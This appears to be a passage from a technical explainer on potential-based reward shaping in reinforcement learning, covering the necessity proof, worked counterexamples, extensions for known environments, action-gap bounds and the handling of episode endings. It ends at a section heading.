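One possible cause is that an agent receives a small positive shaping reward for standing still in a state with negative potential. At a potential of −1 with γ = 0.99, this reward is −0.99 + 1 = 0.01 per step. In the failed runs, episodes that ran out of time had undiscounted returns of 2.5 to 2.8, compared with about 2.1 for episodes that reached the goal. The discounted return still favours the goal, but PPO learns from rescaled rewards and from estimates over shorter stretches.

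To test this explanation, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential, which turns the gain from standing still into a loss. Even then, two of ten runs never learned, and the average success rate was 0.61, so the gain from standing still can't be the whole cause.

They suggest that the small view itself may be the cause, but they did not test this. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of each state. If the critic's estimates are lower by exactly Φ(s), the shaping rewards cancel out of every update, much as in Wiewiora's result. But Φ depends on the agent's position on the full map, which the critic's input does not include.

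### Potentials that point the wrong way

A potential learned from data can rank states incorrectly. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) builds potentials for a simulated robot arm by showing a model pairs of images and asking which is closer to the goal. To measure the effect of errors, the experimenters replaced the model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate, and ran each setting 20 times on a door-opening task. When more than half of the answers were wrong, the potential steered the arm away from the door, and early learning tended to be worse than with no shaping. Even when every answer was wrong, the agents still learned to collect the task's own reward.

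That recovery depended on the algorithm's random exploration eventually finding the goal. In five runs per task, adding the learned score directly as a reward, without the potential form, led some agents to settle on worse policies.

An agent trained only briefly may not recover from a misleading potential in time. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* describes agents that cross windy grids with lava and coins. The potentials came from records of other agents that could sense the wind before moving. The learner could not sense it, so a route that had been safe for them could be deadly for it. After 20,000 training steps, the experimenters measured the share of states in which the learner had learned a best action. In one maze, the share was 3% without shaping, and also 3% when the potential came from a neural network trained on the records. It was 24% when the potential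 was the average value in the records, and 90% when the potential was an upper bound on the value that allowed for the unseen wind.

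## Why can any other shaping reward be made to change the best policy?

The potential form is the only one that always preserves the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell qualify this claim in the abstract of their 1999 paper, writing that any other change to the reward "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the task.

An appendix to *Robusta* reprints the full statement, which starts from a given set of states, a set of actions, a discount factor γ and a shaping reward F. If no potential produces F, there are transition probabilities and a task reward R for which no policy optimal under R + F is optimal under R. If γ = 1, these transitions also meet the 1999 condition that every policy reaches the absorbing state.

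The task is chosen after F, so the theorem shows only that each such F changes the best policy in some task, not in every task. In the ring with γ = 0.9, leaving γ out of the shaping reward changed the best policy when the goal was worth 0.5, but not when it was worth 5.

According to the abstract, multiplying all rewards by a positive constant also preserves the best policy. Doubling the rewards, for example, is the same as adding F = R, which usually isn't potential-based. This isn't a true exception, because F is safe only for the particular R the designer copied it from. If F stays fixed and the task reward changes, the best policy can change.

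The proof must construct a task in which adding the shaping reward F leads the agent to a policy that is suboptimal in the original task. The original task's reward can't be zero everywhere, because every policy would then be optimal. The proof therefore needs a small task reward that opposes F. It treats shaping rewards that depend on the action separately from those that depend only on the current and next states.

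### Two actions with the same result

Suppose F gives a larger reward for moving from x to y by action a than by action b, and let D be the difference. Now build an environment in which both actions always take the agent from x to y, and let the task pay D/2 for b and nothing for a. Counting only the reward for this move, the choices are:

| Action at x | Original task | Shaped task |
|---|---|---|
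| a | 0 | F(x, b, y) + D |
| b | D/2 | F(x, b, y) + D/2 |

The agent's future from y is the same either way. Action b is therefore better by D/2 in the original task, and action a is better by D/2 in the shaped one. If x has other actions, a large enough penalty on each makes them bad choices in both tasks.

*Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on training language models from preferences, warns against two shaping rewards of this kind: a multiple of a learned action value, and a multiple of the log probability that a learned policy gives to the action. According to the paper's proof, such terms don't cancel along a trajectory, so the optimal policy may change. The proof doesn't show that it ever does, but the environment with two equivalent actions is an example where it does.

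Suppose the learned policy takes *a* with probability 0.8 and *b* with probability 0.2, and *F* is the natural logarithm of these probabilities. The difference *D* is then ln 4, or about 1.39. If the task gives a reward of 0.69 for *b* and 0 for *a*, an agent trained with this *F* will choose *a* and miss that reward.

### Comparing two paths

Now suppose F doesn't depend on the action, so we can write it as F(s, s'). Fix any state z or, if γ = 1, let z be the absorbing state. For each pair of states x and y, define

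Δ = F(x, y) + γF(y, z) − F(x, z) − γF(z, z).

Δ compares the shaping rewards of two paths that take the agent from x to z in two moves. The first path goes through y and earns F(x, y) + γF(y, z). The second goes straight to z and stays there for one move, which earns F(x, z) + γF(z, z). Together the paths form a diamond, and Δ is its curl.

If F has a potential, the telescoping identity gives both paths the same total, γ²Φ(z) − Φ(x), and so Δ = 0.

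The converse is the important step: if Δ = 0 for all x and y, with z fixed, then F has a potential. To prove it, we can use the potential that Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, define in their own version of the proof. It is minus the total shaping reward for going to z and staying there forever:

Φ(s) = −[F(s, z) + γF(z, z) + γ²F(z, z) + …].

When we subtract Φ(x) from γΦ(y), all the terms in F(z, z) cancel except one:

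γΦ(y) − Φ(x) = F(x, z) + γF(z, z) − γF(y, z).

Comparing this with the definition of Δ gives

F(x, y) = γΦ(y) − Φ(x) + Δ.

So Δ is the amount by which F departs from the potential form on the move from x to y. If F isn't potential-based, Δ must be nonzero for some x and y.

For γ = 1, the absorbing state gives no reward, so F(z, z) = 0 and the potential is just −F(s, z).

### The environment that defeats F

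For a pair x and y with a nonzero Δ, we can build an environment where the only choice is at x. One action there leads to z, and every other action leads to y. From y, all actions lead to z, where the agent stays forever. The task reward is Δ/2 for the direct move from x to z and 0 for every other move.

From the third move onwards, the agent is at z and earns the same amount of shaping reward, K, whichever route it took.

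| Route from x | Original task | Shaped task |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to z | Δ/2 | F(x, z) + γF(z, z) + Δ/2 + K |
| Through y | 0 | F(x, y) + γF(y, z) + K |

In the original task, the direct route's total reward is Δ/2 higher than that of the route through y. F adds Δ more to the route through y than to the direct route, so in the shaped task the route through y is better by Δ/2.

If Δ is positive, the direct route is best in the original task and the route through y is best in the shaped task. If Δ is negative, it acts as a penalty, and the two best routes are swapped. Either way, each task has only one best route from x, and that route differs between the tasks. No policy is therefore optimal in both, which proves the theorem when x, y and z are three different states.

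As an example with γ = 1, suppose a designer gives a bonus of 1 for every move that brings the agent closer to the goal, however large the move. Let x be two units from the goal, y one unit from it, and z the goal itself. Then

Δ = 1 + 1 − 1 − 0 = 1.

In the task where this bonus changes the best policy, going straight to the goal gives a reward of 0.5. With the bonus added, going straight there is worth 1.5, but going through y is worth 2. The agent takes the slower route because it can collect the bonus in two parts along the way.

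This agent never retreats or circles, and every policy reaches the goal within two moves, so banning loops or penalizing moves away from the goal would not help. But the designer's environment may not offer a choice between one long move and two short ones. The 1999 abstract allows for a designer who knows this, because it makes an exception for further assumptions about the environment.

### What Δ has to do with cycles

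For γ = 1, a nonzero Δ amounts to having a cycle that doesn't sum to zero. Suppose that in a different environment the agent can also move from z back to x, and that staying at z earns nothing. Adding the move back to each path gives two cycles whose sums differ by Δ, so they can't both be zero.

In the example with the goal, a penalty of 1 for moving from z to x makes the rewards for going directly from x to z and back sum to zero. Going around the triangle through y then earns 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which is Δ. An agent that can return to x can collect this reward repeatedly, while an agent that stops at z collects it once by taking the slower route through y.

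### When two of the states are the same

The pair with a nonzero Δ may not give three different states. If y = z, the two paths are identical and Δ is zero, so this case never arises. The other two cases need a slightly different environment.

If x = y, going "through y" means waiting at x. Suppose the agent chooses at x between waiting and moving to z, and the move again earns a reward of Δ/2. Waiting forever gains the difference Δ on every step, for a discounted total of Δ/(1 − γ). In the shaped task, waiting is better than leaving by Δ/(1 − γ) − Δ/2. This has the same sign as Δ, so shaping still reverses the preference.

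When γ = 1, the rules don't allow an agent to wait forever, so each wait has a fixed chance of ending in z. The task's reward for leaving deliberately is then half of what the shaping rewards add for waiting.

If x = z, the agent chooses between staying at z and making a round trip to y. The original task gives a reward of Δ/2 each time the agent stays. When the agent repeats its choice forever, the return from staying is higher by Δ/(2(1 − γ)) in the original task, but the return from the round trip is higher by Δ/(2(1 + γ)) in the shaped task. Shaping therefore changes the best policy in this case too. This case arises only when γ is below 1, because the agent has no choices left in the absorbing state of an undiscounted task.

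### The shorter version of the proof

In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) extend the theorem to games with several players. They replace the optimal policy with a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own policy. For necessity, they say only that if F isn't potential-based, there "may exist" a game in which the equilibrium changes. But their proof constructs such a game, so it supports the stronger wording of the 1999 theorem.

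Their game has the same three states and the same payment of Δ/2. Only the first player's choice affects where the game goes, so in effect it is a task for a single agent. The difference lies in the potential. Lu and colleagues set Φ(s) = −F(s, z) for discounted games too, which leaves out the reward for staying at z:

Δ = F(x, y) + γF(y, z) − F(x, z).

This is correct if staying at z earns no shaping reward, as when z ends the game. It can be wrong if shaping rewards continue there. Suppose γ = 0.9 and F gives a bonus of 1 for every move, including staying put. The short formula gives Δ = 1 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.9, which would wrongly imply that the bonus can change the best policy. The full formula subtracts another 0.9 and gives zero, which is correct because a constant bonus that never stops is potential-based.

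The short formula would have the task pay 0.45 for the direct move:

| Route from x | Original task | Bonus continues at z | Bonus stops at z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to z | 0.45 | 10.45 | 1.45 |
| Through y | 0 | 10 | 1.9 |

The preference flips only if the bonus stops at z. The agent then earns one more bonus by taking the longer route.

Lidayan and colleagues keep the full sum over the time spent at z and allow F to depend on everything the agent has experienced. Their proof needs more care because that experience includes the task's own rewards. The environment is otherwise the same, with a reward Δ/2 higher for the direct move than for the move to y.

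### Leaving out the γ, without a loop

Parr notes that people sometimes leave the discount factor out of the shaping formula. The construction shows that this mistake can change the best policy even when there are no cycles of states.

Let γ = 0.9, let the potentials of x, y and z be 0, 1 and 2, and let F(s, s') = Φ(s') − Φ(s). Then

Δ = 1 + 0.9 × 1 − 2 − 0.9 × 0 = −0.1.

Δ is negative, so the task gives a penalty of 0.05 for going straight to z. The table shows the returns over the first two moves, since both routes have the same rewards after that.

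| Route from x | No shaping | Φ(s') − Φ(s) | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to z | −0.05 | 1.95 | 1.57 |
| Through y | 0 | 1.9 | 1.62 |

The route through y is better by 0.05 in the original task. If the shaping formula omits γ, the direct route becomes better by 0.05. With the correct formula, both routes earn shaping rewards of 1.62, so they differ only by the penalty, and the route through y remains better.

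The result follows from a simple rule about bonuses for arriving in a state. If F(s, s') = g(s') for some function g, then

Δ = g(y) + γg(z) − g(z) − γg(z) = g(y) − g(z).

Such a bonus passes the test only if it is the same for every state. Leaving out the γ adds a bonus of (1 − γ)Φ(s') to the correct shaping reward. The correct part contributes nothing to Δ, so Δ = (1 − γ)[Φ(y) − Φ(z)], which is 0.1 × (1 − 2) = −0.1 here.

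Bonuses of this kind can fail even on standard tasks. Lidayan and colleagues tested one on Mountain Car, in which an agent has to rock a car up a hill, with at most 200 steps per episode. They added a reward for the car's current distance from the lowest point of the valley and trained agents with PPO in ten runs. The agents got further up the slopes early in training, but later avoided the goal so that they could keep collecting the extra reward.

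Using the same distance as a potential removed the reason to avoid the goal but didn't help the agents learn. Lidayan and colleagues suggest this may be because a car that climbs higher soon receives larger negative shaping rewards when it rolls back.

### How much the agent can lose

A reward of Δ/2 makes the proof symmetrical, but any reward strictly between 0 and Δ reverses the preference. If the task gives a reward of m for the direct move, the agent's choice in the shaped task loses it |m| in the original task, while the shaped task favours that choice by |Δ − m|. Moving m towards Δ brings the loss arbitrarily close to |Δ|.

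In the example without the γ, if the direct move has a penalty of 0.099, the direct route is still better by 0.001 in the shaped task, so the agent takes it and loses 0.099. At a penalty of exactly 0.1, the two routes tie in the shaped task, and the agent could choose either. With a larger penalty, the agent chooses correctly despite the mistake in F. So when |Δ| is small, F can make the agent choose the wrong route in this environment only if the two routes are almost equally good before shaping.

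Repeating the choice can make the loss larger. In this example, γ is still 0.9 and the shaping reward again omits the factor γ, but x now has a potential of 2 and z a potential of 0. The agent can wait at x, which earns a shaping reward of 0 per step, or leave for z, which earns −2. An agent trained with this shaping reward will wait forever rather than leave for any task reward below 2, so it can lose almost 2. The formula for x = y gives Δ = 0.2, which is smaller by a factor of 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

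The loss that shaping can cause is also bounded. The identity F(x, y) = γΦ(y) − Φ(x) + Δ splits any bounded F that doesn't depend on the action into a potential part, which leaves the best policy unchanged, and an error Δ. Suppose γ is below 1 and |Δ| ≤ ε on every move. Apart from the shift of −Φ(s) that all policies share, shaping then changes a policy's value by at most ε/(1 − γ). In the worst case, it raises the value of the policy the agent chooses by this amount and lowers that of the best policy by the same amount, so the agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.2, whatever the environment and the task reward.

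## Is the potential form still necessary when something is known about the environment?

The 1999 theorem concerns a designer who wants one guarantee for every environment and task. Bahrpeyma notes that people sometimes take it to mean the stronger claim that all useful shaping must have the potential form. Most designers know something about their environment. Some can only rule out certain moves, while others have a complete simulator and may also know the task reward.

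### When some transitions are impossible

An environment in which a shaping reward changes the optimal policy may require moves that the designer knows can't happen. An agent on a grid, for example, can't jump to a distant square. Jenner and colleagues represent this knowledge as a transition graph whose arrows are the moves that might be possible. An environment is compatible with the graph if it uses no other moves, though it need not use every arrow. In their example, a grid of four squares, the graph excludes diagonal moves, direct moves between the two left squares and upward moves on the right. Further walls may block some of the remaining moves.

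The potential form usually remains necessary. The theorem that establishes this assumes that γ is below 1, that F is bounded and that the graph has "distinguishing actions". A graph has distinguishing actions if, whenever a state s has arrows to two different states s' and s'', one action might lead to s' and a different action might lead to s''. Some compatible environment then lets the agent choose between s' and s''. Under these assumptions, F preserves the optimal policies for every compatible environment and every task reward if and only if it is conservative, and so comes from a bounded potential. The 1999 version of the theorem required every transition to be possible.

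A designer who knows that some moves can't happen can give those moves any shaping reward. Suppose γ = 0.9 and every move towards the goal earns a bonus of 1, whatever its length. If the agent can only move one unit at a time, this bonus fits potentials of 0, −1, −1.9 and −2.71 at distances of 0, 1, 2 and 3, provided that moves away from the goal get the matching penalties, such as −0.71 for moving from distance 1 to distance 2. A jump from distance 2 straight to the goal would need a bonus of 1.9 to fit these potentials, but a bonus of 1 does no harm if the agent can't make that jump.

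### A gap in the proof, and a repair

The printed proof takes two infinite trajectories from the same state and builds an environment in which every transition along both is deterministic. If the same action would have to lead to two different states, the proof replaces it with a different action on one of the trajectories. This doesn't change the discounted total of F along that trajectory, because a safe F can't depend on the action. All policies tie under a safe F, so the two trajectories have the same discounted total, and F is therefore conservative.

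This construction can require more actions than a state has. Suppose a hub has two actions, each of which might lead to x, y or z, and all three lead back to the hub. The graph has distinguishing actions, since the two actions can separate any two of the destinations. But a trajectory that visits x, then y, then z makes three different moves from the hub, and two actions can make only two of them certain.

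The theorem is still true, and a proof that changes one state's successor at a time avoids the problem. A plan assigns one possible next state to every state. Let W(s) be the discounted total of F when the agent follows a given plan from s.

1. Take a second plan that differs from the first at a single state x, where it leads to z instead of y.
2. Build an environment in which one action at x always leads to y and a different one always leads to z. Distinguishing actions make this possible. In every other state, one action leading to the planned next state is enough.
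3. Both plans are now policies in the same environment. They tie under F, so W is the same for both.
4. With finitely many states, a series of such changes turns any plan into any other, so W doesn't depend on the plan.

Every possible move from s to s' is part of some plan, so W(s) = F(s, s') + γW(s'). Setting Φ = −W gives the potential form, F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

If there are infinitely many states, we can change the first plan to match the second for N steps from the starting state. The remaining difference between their totals is at most 2cγᴺ/(1 − γ), where c is the largest absolute value of F, and this bound goes to zero as N grows.

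### States with a single action

The theorem doesn't apply if a state has several possible successors but only one action. Suppose the only action at x leads by chance either to y or straight to an absorbing state z, and the only action at y leads to z. Let F be 1 for every move until the agent reaches z, and 0 afterward. With γ = 0.9, the route through y requires Φ(x) = −1.9 and the direct route requires Φ(x) = −1, so no potential produces F. But F can't change the optimal policy, because the agent never has a choice of action.

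The potential form can become necessary again if the agent has an earlier choice. For example, the environment might also have a state w, where the agent chooses between going to x and going straight to z. If x leads to y with probability p, the expected shaping total from x is 1 + 0.9p. The total for going straight from w to z doesn't depend on p, so the two options can't have equal totals for every p. The designer doesn't know p, so F is no longer safe in every compatible environment.

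In this larger graph only the potential form is safe, although x still lacks distinguishing actions. The condition is therefore sufficient for the theorem but not necessary. Jenner and colleagues leave open how far it can be weakened.

### When the transition probabilities are known but the task is not

A designer with an accurate simulator knows every transition probability but may want to reuse one shaping reward F for many tasks. Jenner and colleagues apply a test across all compatible environments that also works for a single known one. Adding F leaves the optimal policies unchanged for every task reward exactly when all policies are equally good under F alone.

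This test leads to an exact formula. Suppose all policies tie, and let W(s) be their common value from s under F. The agent gets the same value whichever action it takes first, so for every action a,

W(s) = Σ P(s' | s, a) [ F(s, a, s') + γW(s') ].

With Φ = −W, this becomes

Σ P(s' | s, a) F(s, a, s') = Σ P(s' | s, a) γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The left side is the expected shaping reward for taking action a in state s. Only this expectation must have the potential form, while the rewards for individual outcomes can vary. The converse also holds, since an F that satisfies the formula with a bounded Φ gives every policy the value −Φ(s).

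A designer can test a given F by picking any policy, calculating its values under F, and checking whether every action in every state gives the same value as following the policy. Skalse and Abate use the same calculation in value-adjusted levelling, a procedure for comparing reward functions. The procedure turns F into zero everywhere exactly when F passes this test.

Suppose the exit from C in the ring works 80% of the time and otherwise jams and sends the agent back to B. Let F be 1 when the exit works, −4 when it jams, and 0 for every other move. No potential produces this F. But its expected value is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0 for each attempt, so it doesn't change the value of any policy.

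The extra freedom can be large. With ten states and four actions, F has 400 values, one for each combination of state, action and next state. For γ below 1, the potential form leaves the designer ten free numbers, the potentials, while the expected-potential condition leaves 370, because it imposes only three equations per state, one for each action beyond the first. *STARC* (2023), a paper on measuring differences between rewards, notes the underlying fact that these safe rewards form a linear subspace, so their sums and multiples are also safe.

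In a deterministic environment, most of that freedom has no effect. Each action has only one outcome, so 360 of the 370 free numbers belong to transitions that never happen, and the other ten are the potentials.

### When the simulator is wrong

Shaping that relies on known probabilities may fail if those probabilities are slightly off. Suppose the exit actually jams 30% of the time and reaching the goal is worth 0.5. With γ = 0.9, always trying to leave is worth 0.46 from C in the original task, while circling is worth 0. The shaping reward now averages −0.5 per attempt, which lowers the value of trying to leave to −0.20, so the agent learns to circle.

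*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* shows that a change to the reward can leave all expected rewards in one environment the same, yet produce any expected reward chosen for each state and action in a second environment, wherever the two environments' transition probabilities differ. For example, if the exit jams 20% of the time, rewards of −20 for success and 80 for a jam average 0, but if it jams 30% of the time, they average 10.

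The theorem doesn't limit the size of the rewards. If the true jam rate were 21%, an average of 10 would require rewards of −200 and 800. Keeping F small therefore limits the damage from a small error. With the original rewards of 1 and −4, each percentage point of error shifts the average by only 0.05. Potential-based shaping doesn't need this precaution because it is safe whatever the jam rate.

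### A catalogue of harmless changes

The same paper lists which changes to a reward preserve various results in a fixed environment. It uses "S'-redistribution" for a change that leaves the expected reward the same for every state and action. Examples include the rewards of 1 and −4 for the exit and any change to the reward for an impossible transition. An F is safe for every task in a known environment if it combines potential-based shaping with S'-redistribution.

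| What must stay the same | Changes that preserve it |
|---|---|
| Optimal action values, Q∗ | Redistribution |
| Softmax policy based on Q∗ | Redistribution and potential-based shaping |
| Ranking of all policies | Redistribution, potential-based shaping and positive scaling |
| Set of optimal policies | Any change that keeps exactly the same actions optimal |

The paper left the question of ranking all policies to future work, and *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* answered it. A policy's return is a sum of rewards weighted by the discounted frequency of each transition. If two such sums rank every policy in the same order, they can differ only by a positive scaling factor and a constant, which comes from rewards under which all policies have the same return.

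If the designer wants to preserve the whole ranking, knowing the task reward R adds very little freedom. Each safe shaping reward is the sum of a shaping reward that is safe for every task and (c − 1)R, for some positive c. In the example with 400 values, this usually raises the number of free parameters from 370 to 371.

### When both the transitions and the task are known

Much more is possible if only the optimal policies have to survive. The catalogue's last class lets the designer choose any function ψ as the new optimal value and then adjust the rewards to fit it. For each action, calculate

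Σ P(s' | s, a) [ R(s, a, s') + F(s, a, s') + γψ(s') ].

This must equal ψ(s) if the action was optimal in the original task, and be smaller than ψ(s), by any amount, if it was not.

In the ring with γ = 0.9 and a goal worth 5, a bonus for moving from C to A leaves the best policy unchanged if it is below 1.355, the difference in value between leaving and making another lap. Equal bonuses for A to B and B to C, the kind that made the bicycle ride in circles, are also safe if each is below about 0.79. At 1 each, as before, circling forever is worth more than reaching the goal.

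However, a policy that is near-optimal in the shaped task may be far from optimal in the original, even if both tasks have the same best policy. With a bonus of 1.35 for the move from C to A, an agent that never leaves earns 4.98 from C in the shaped task, only 0.02 less than the best policy. In the original task, it earns nothing, which is 5 less than the best policy. Because learning algorithms often don't find an exact optimum, the paper with the catalogue suggests preserving the whole ranking of policies.

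### The action-gap bound

A simple test for this case uses only the size of F. Suppose each state has one best action, and let g be the smallest gap between the best and second-best values of Q∗ in any state. If F is never larger than m in size, adding it changes every policy's value, and therefore every entry of Q∗, by at most m/(1 − γ). In the worst case, the best action's value falls by that amount and a rival's rises by the same amount. The best action stays ahead if

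2m/(1 − γ) < g.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) proves this bound as a step towards its results on learning under constraints. No better bound is possible from m, g and γ alone. Suppose two actions lead to different states where the agent stays forever, and F is always −m on the better route and m on the worse one. The worse route becomes optimal under the shaped reward as soon as 2m/(1 − γ) exceeds g.

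The factor of 2 disappears if F is always a penalty. *IncentRL* (2026), which studies weighted penalties that guide an agent by preferences, requires only that m/(1 − γ) be less than g. The condition depends on the spread between the largest and smallest values of F, because adding a constant to every reward forever does not change the ranking. The spread is 2m if F can have either sign and m if F is only a penalty or only a bonus. A bounded potential-based term does not change the ranking either, so a designer can subtract any such term from F before applying the test.

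In the ring, g is 1.355, so the general test allows values of F up to about 0.068, or up to 0.136 if F is never negative. The true limit for equal bonuses on the moves from A to B and from B to C was 0.79, so the test rejects many harmless bonuses.

The general test becomes much stricter as γ approaches 1. With γ = 0.99, another lap reduces the return only slightly, so g falls to 0.149, while F has longer to accumulate. The test then allows only 0.0007, although the true limit for the two bonuses is about 0.075.

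Usually the designer doesn't know g, because finding it means solving the task. *IncentRL* likewise warns that its condition is not a practical certificate unless the gap and the largest penalty are known. In simple tasks, though, the designer may be able to work g out. One example is a deterministic 25 × 25 grid with γ = 0.95 and a reward of 1 only for reaching the opposite corner. The start has a value of 0.95⁴⁷, or about 0.09, and bumping into a wall there wastes one move, which reduces that value by 5%. The smallest gap is thus about 0.0045, and F must be no larger than 0.0001 to pass the test.

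This grid also has ties, since moving right and moving down are often equally good. Any F, however small, can break such a tie unless it is exactly balanced. If g is the gap between the optimal actions and the best of the others, the test still guarantees the weak form of invariance, so an agent trained with F never learns a worse route, but it doesn't guarantee the strong form.

When the gap is unknown, *IncentRL* instead bounds the loss. An agent that is optimal under the penalized reward loses at most m/(1 − γ) in task return, and an agent within ε of optimal loses at most ε more. But a very heavy penalty outweighs the task. If β is the penalty's weight and no task reward exceeds r in absolute value, the agent's unweighted penalty total is within 2r/(β(1 − γ)) of the lowest achievable total.

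### Estimating the task's values during training

An agent can also estimate the values it needs as it learns. Bahrpeyma describes Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), a 2025 method by Forbes and colleagues that uses such estimates to correct exploration bonuses. The agent estimates values separately for the task reward and the bonus. If an action's estimated task value is below the current policy's average, ADOPS lowers its bonus where necessary, so that the action's combined value is slightly below that of the state. For other actions, ADOPS raises the bonus where necessary, so that their combined value is at least that of the state.

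The combined state value serves the same purpose as ψ in the catalogue's last class, but it is an estimate. This is why ADOPS can allow bonuses that no potential produces. Its guarantee assumes that training ends with stable policies, which is harder to verify than the form of F.

According to Bahrpeyma, ADOPS kept the benefit of exploration bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game where rewards are rare. Earlier potential-based corrections did no better there than exploration without shaping.

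The table lists the safe shaping rewards for each level of knowledge, assuming γ is below 1 and all rewards and potentials are bounded.

| What the designer knows | Which shaping rewards are safe |
|---|---|
| Only the states, the actions and γ | F has the potential form on every transition |
| Which transitions are impossible, in a graph with distinguishing actions | F has the potential form on every possible transition |
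| All transition probabilities, but not the task | The expected value of F for each state and action has the potential form |
| All transition probabilities and the task, if the ranking of all policies must survive | As in the row above, plus (c − 1)R for any positive c |
| All transition probabilities and the task, if only the optimal policies must survive | Any F that keeps exactly the same actions optimal, including any with 2·max\|F\|/(1 − γ) below the smallest action gap when each state has one best action |

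## What goes wrong at the end of an episode?

The last move of an episode is not part of any cycle, because the agent never returns from the terminal state. A shaping reward can therefore sum to zero around every cycle and still change the best policy.

An example with γ = 1 has two rooms, x and y, connected by a two-way door. Each room also has an exit that ends the episode. The task reward is 1 for taking y's exit and 0 for any other move. The shaping reward F is 5 for taking x's exit and 0 for any other move. The only cycles go back and forth between the rooms, and F is 0 on those moves, so F sums to zero around every cycle.

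| Exit | Original task | Shaped task |
|---|---|---|
| From x | 0 | 5 |
| From y | 1 | 1 |

The agent should leave from y, but in the shaped task it leaves from x and earns nothing in the original one.

Whether this F has a potential depends on how we model the end of the episode. Since F is 0 between x and y, the two rooms must have equal potentials, say 0. If both exits lead to the same absorbing state, no potential produces F, because that state would need a potential of 5 for one exit and 0 for the other. If the exits lead to two separate end states, potentials of 5 and 0 produce F exactly. So with several end states, even potential-based shaping can fail to preserve policy invariance.

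### Turning episodes into cycles

Merging all the end states into one and adding an arrow from it back to each starting state repairs the cycle condition. The agent never uses these arrows, which serve only to turn each episode into a cycle. The designer can give each return arrow any shaping reward, and F satisfies the repaired condition if some choice of these rewards makes the shaping rewards around every cycle sum to zero.

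Suppose episodes start at x, and the return arrow has a shaping reward of r. The cycle that leaves directly from x sums to 5 + r, while the cycle that leaves through y sums to r. These sums can't both be zero, so F fails the zero-reward-cycle condition.

All episodes from the same starting state share a return arrow, so under the repaired condition F must add up to the same total over each of them. If every state lies on some route from a start to the end, the return arrows make the graph strongly connected. The earlier proof then shows that F comes from a potential Φ, which has a single value at the merged end state. We can set that value to 0 because F depends only on differences in Φ when γ = 1. The return arrow to a starting state s then has a shaping reward of Φ(s), and the shaping rewards in every episode from s add up to −Φ(s).

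In the undiscounted ring, any bonus for the single exit passes this test. An agent that must eventually leave uses that exit exactly once, so the bonus favours no policy.

### The end term

With discounting, the shaping rewards over an episode of T moves telescope to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The first term, γᵀΦ(s_T), shrinks to zero on an endless trajectory but remains when an episode stops after T moves. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) identifies this term as the source of the problem. The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), but its actions help determine where and when the episode ends.

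In an example from the same paper, an agent in a state with potential 0 chooses between two exits. The table uses γ = 0.9.

| Exit | Task reward | Potential | Shaped reward | Shaped reward with end potentials of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1,000 | 900 | 0 |
| Second | 100 | 10 | 109 | 100 |

The second exit is better in the original task, but the first is better in the shaped one. This reversal happens whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

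The theorem for discounted tasks still holds, because it assumes that the agent keeps collecting shaping rewards after it arrives. Staying at the first exit would give 0.9 × 1,000 − 1,000 = −100 per move. Over an endless stay, the discounted sum of these rewards is −1,000, or −900 after one more move's discount, which exactly cancels the 900. Most training programs stop the episode on arrival, so the agent never receives these negative rewards.

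Grześ's rule sets the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. The last move, from state s, then has a shaping reward of −Φ(s), which cancels the potential the agent has built up. Bahrpeyma points out that this condition is a later addition to the 1999 theorem, and that a designer who learns a potential from data has to impose it explicitly.

Grześ had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward for the last move to zero instead. That moves the problem back one step. Suppose each exit has a hallway in front of it, with potentials of 1,000 and 10. Entering the hallways gives shaping rewards of 900 and 9, and if the last move has no shaping reward, nothing cancels them. If the exits have potentials of zero, the last moves have shaping rewards of −1,000 and −10, which cancel the 900 and the 9 after discounting.

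Giving every end state the same nonzero potential is also safe when γ = 1, because every episode then has the same end term. With γ below 1, the end term is γᵀ times that potential, so it depends on the episode's length, T. In the ring with γ = 0.9 and a goal worth 5, giving G a potential of −6 makes the end term −5.4 when the agent leaves from C. This outweighs the goal reward, so the agent does better by circling forever.

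Nonzero potentials at end states can also create new equilibria in games. Grześ uses a two-move game in which both players receive the same reward. The first player chooses between a safe route worth 9 and a risky one. On the risky route, the players earn 10 if their next actions match and −10 if they don't. Mismatching is not an equilibrium, because the first player could switch to the safe route. But if γ = 1 and the mismatched end state has a potential of 30, mismatching is worth 20 and becomes an equilibrium, because neither player gains by changing.

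Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, give a more general condition. Let the episode end at step N. At every earlier step t, the expected value of

γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φ_t

must not depend on the action the agent takes at step t. If the potential depends only on the state, Φ_t is already fixed when the agent acts, so only the end term matters. A final potential of zero satisfies the condition. So does the same nonzero potential at every end, if all episodes have the same length. The condition also allows both terms to depend on the action as long as the two effects cancel, which Forbes and colleagues use to correct exploration bonuses.

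### What the rule does to bad endings

The rule applies whether an episode ends in failure or success, which is why negative potentials led agents into lava early in training in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments. Early deaths increased more with the smaller view, from 19% of episodes without shaping to 43% with the shortest-path potential and 58% with the straight-line one.

Lowering the potential Φ(s) of squares next to lava to discourage this raises the reward for stepping in, because the move from such a square into lava has a shaping reward of −Φ(s). Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried a reduction of about 0.12 with the larger view. Early deaths were 56%, compared with 53% without the reduction, and learning was no faster.

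Positive potentials avoid this problem but can also make success unattractive. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, the potential is 0 at terminal states and 0.9 times a learned score between 0 and 1 everywhere else. The task reward for reaching the goal is 1, so the move into the goal still earns at least 0.1 after shaping.

### Time limits

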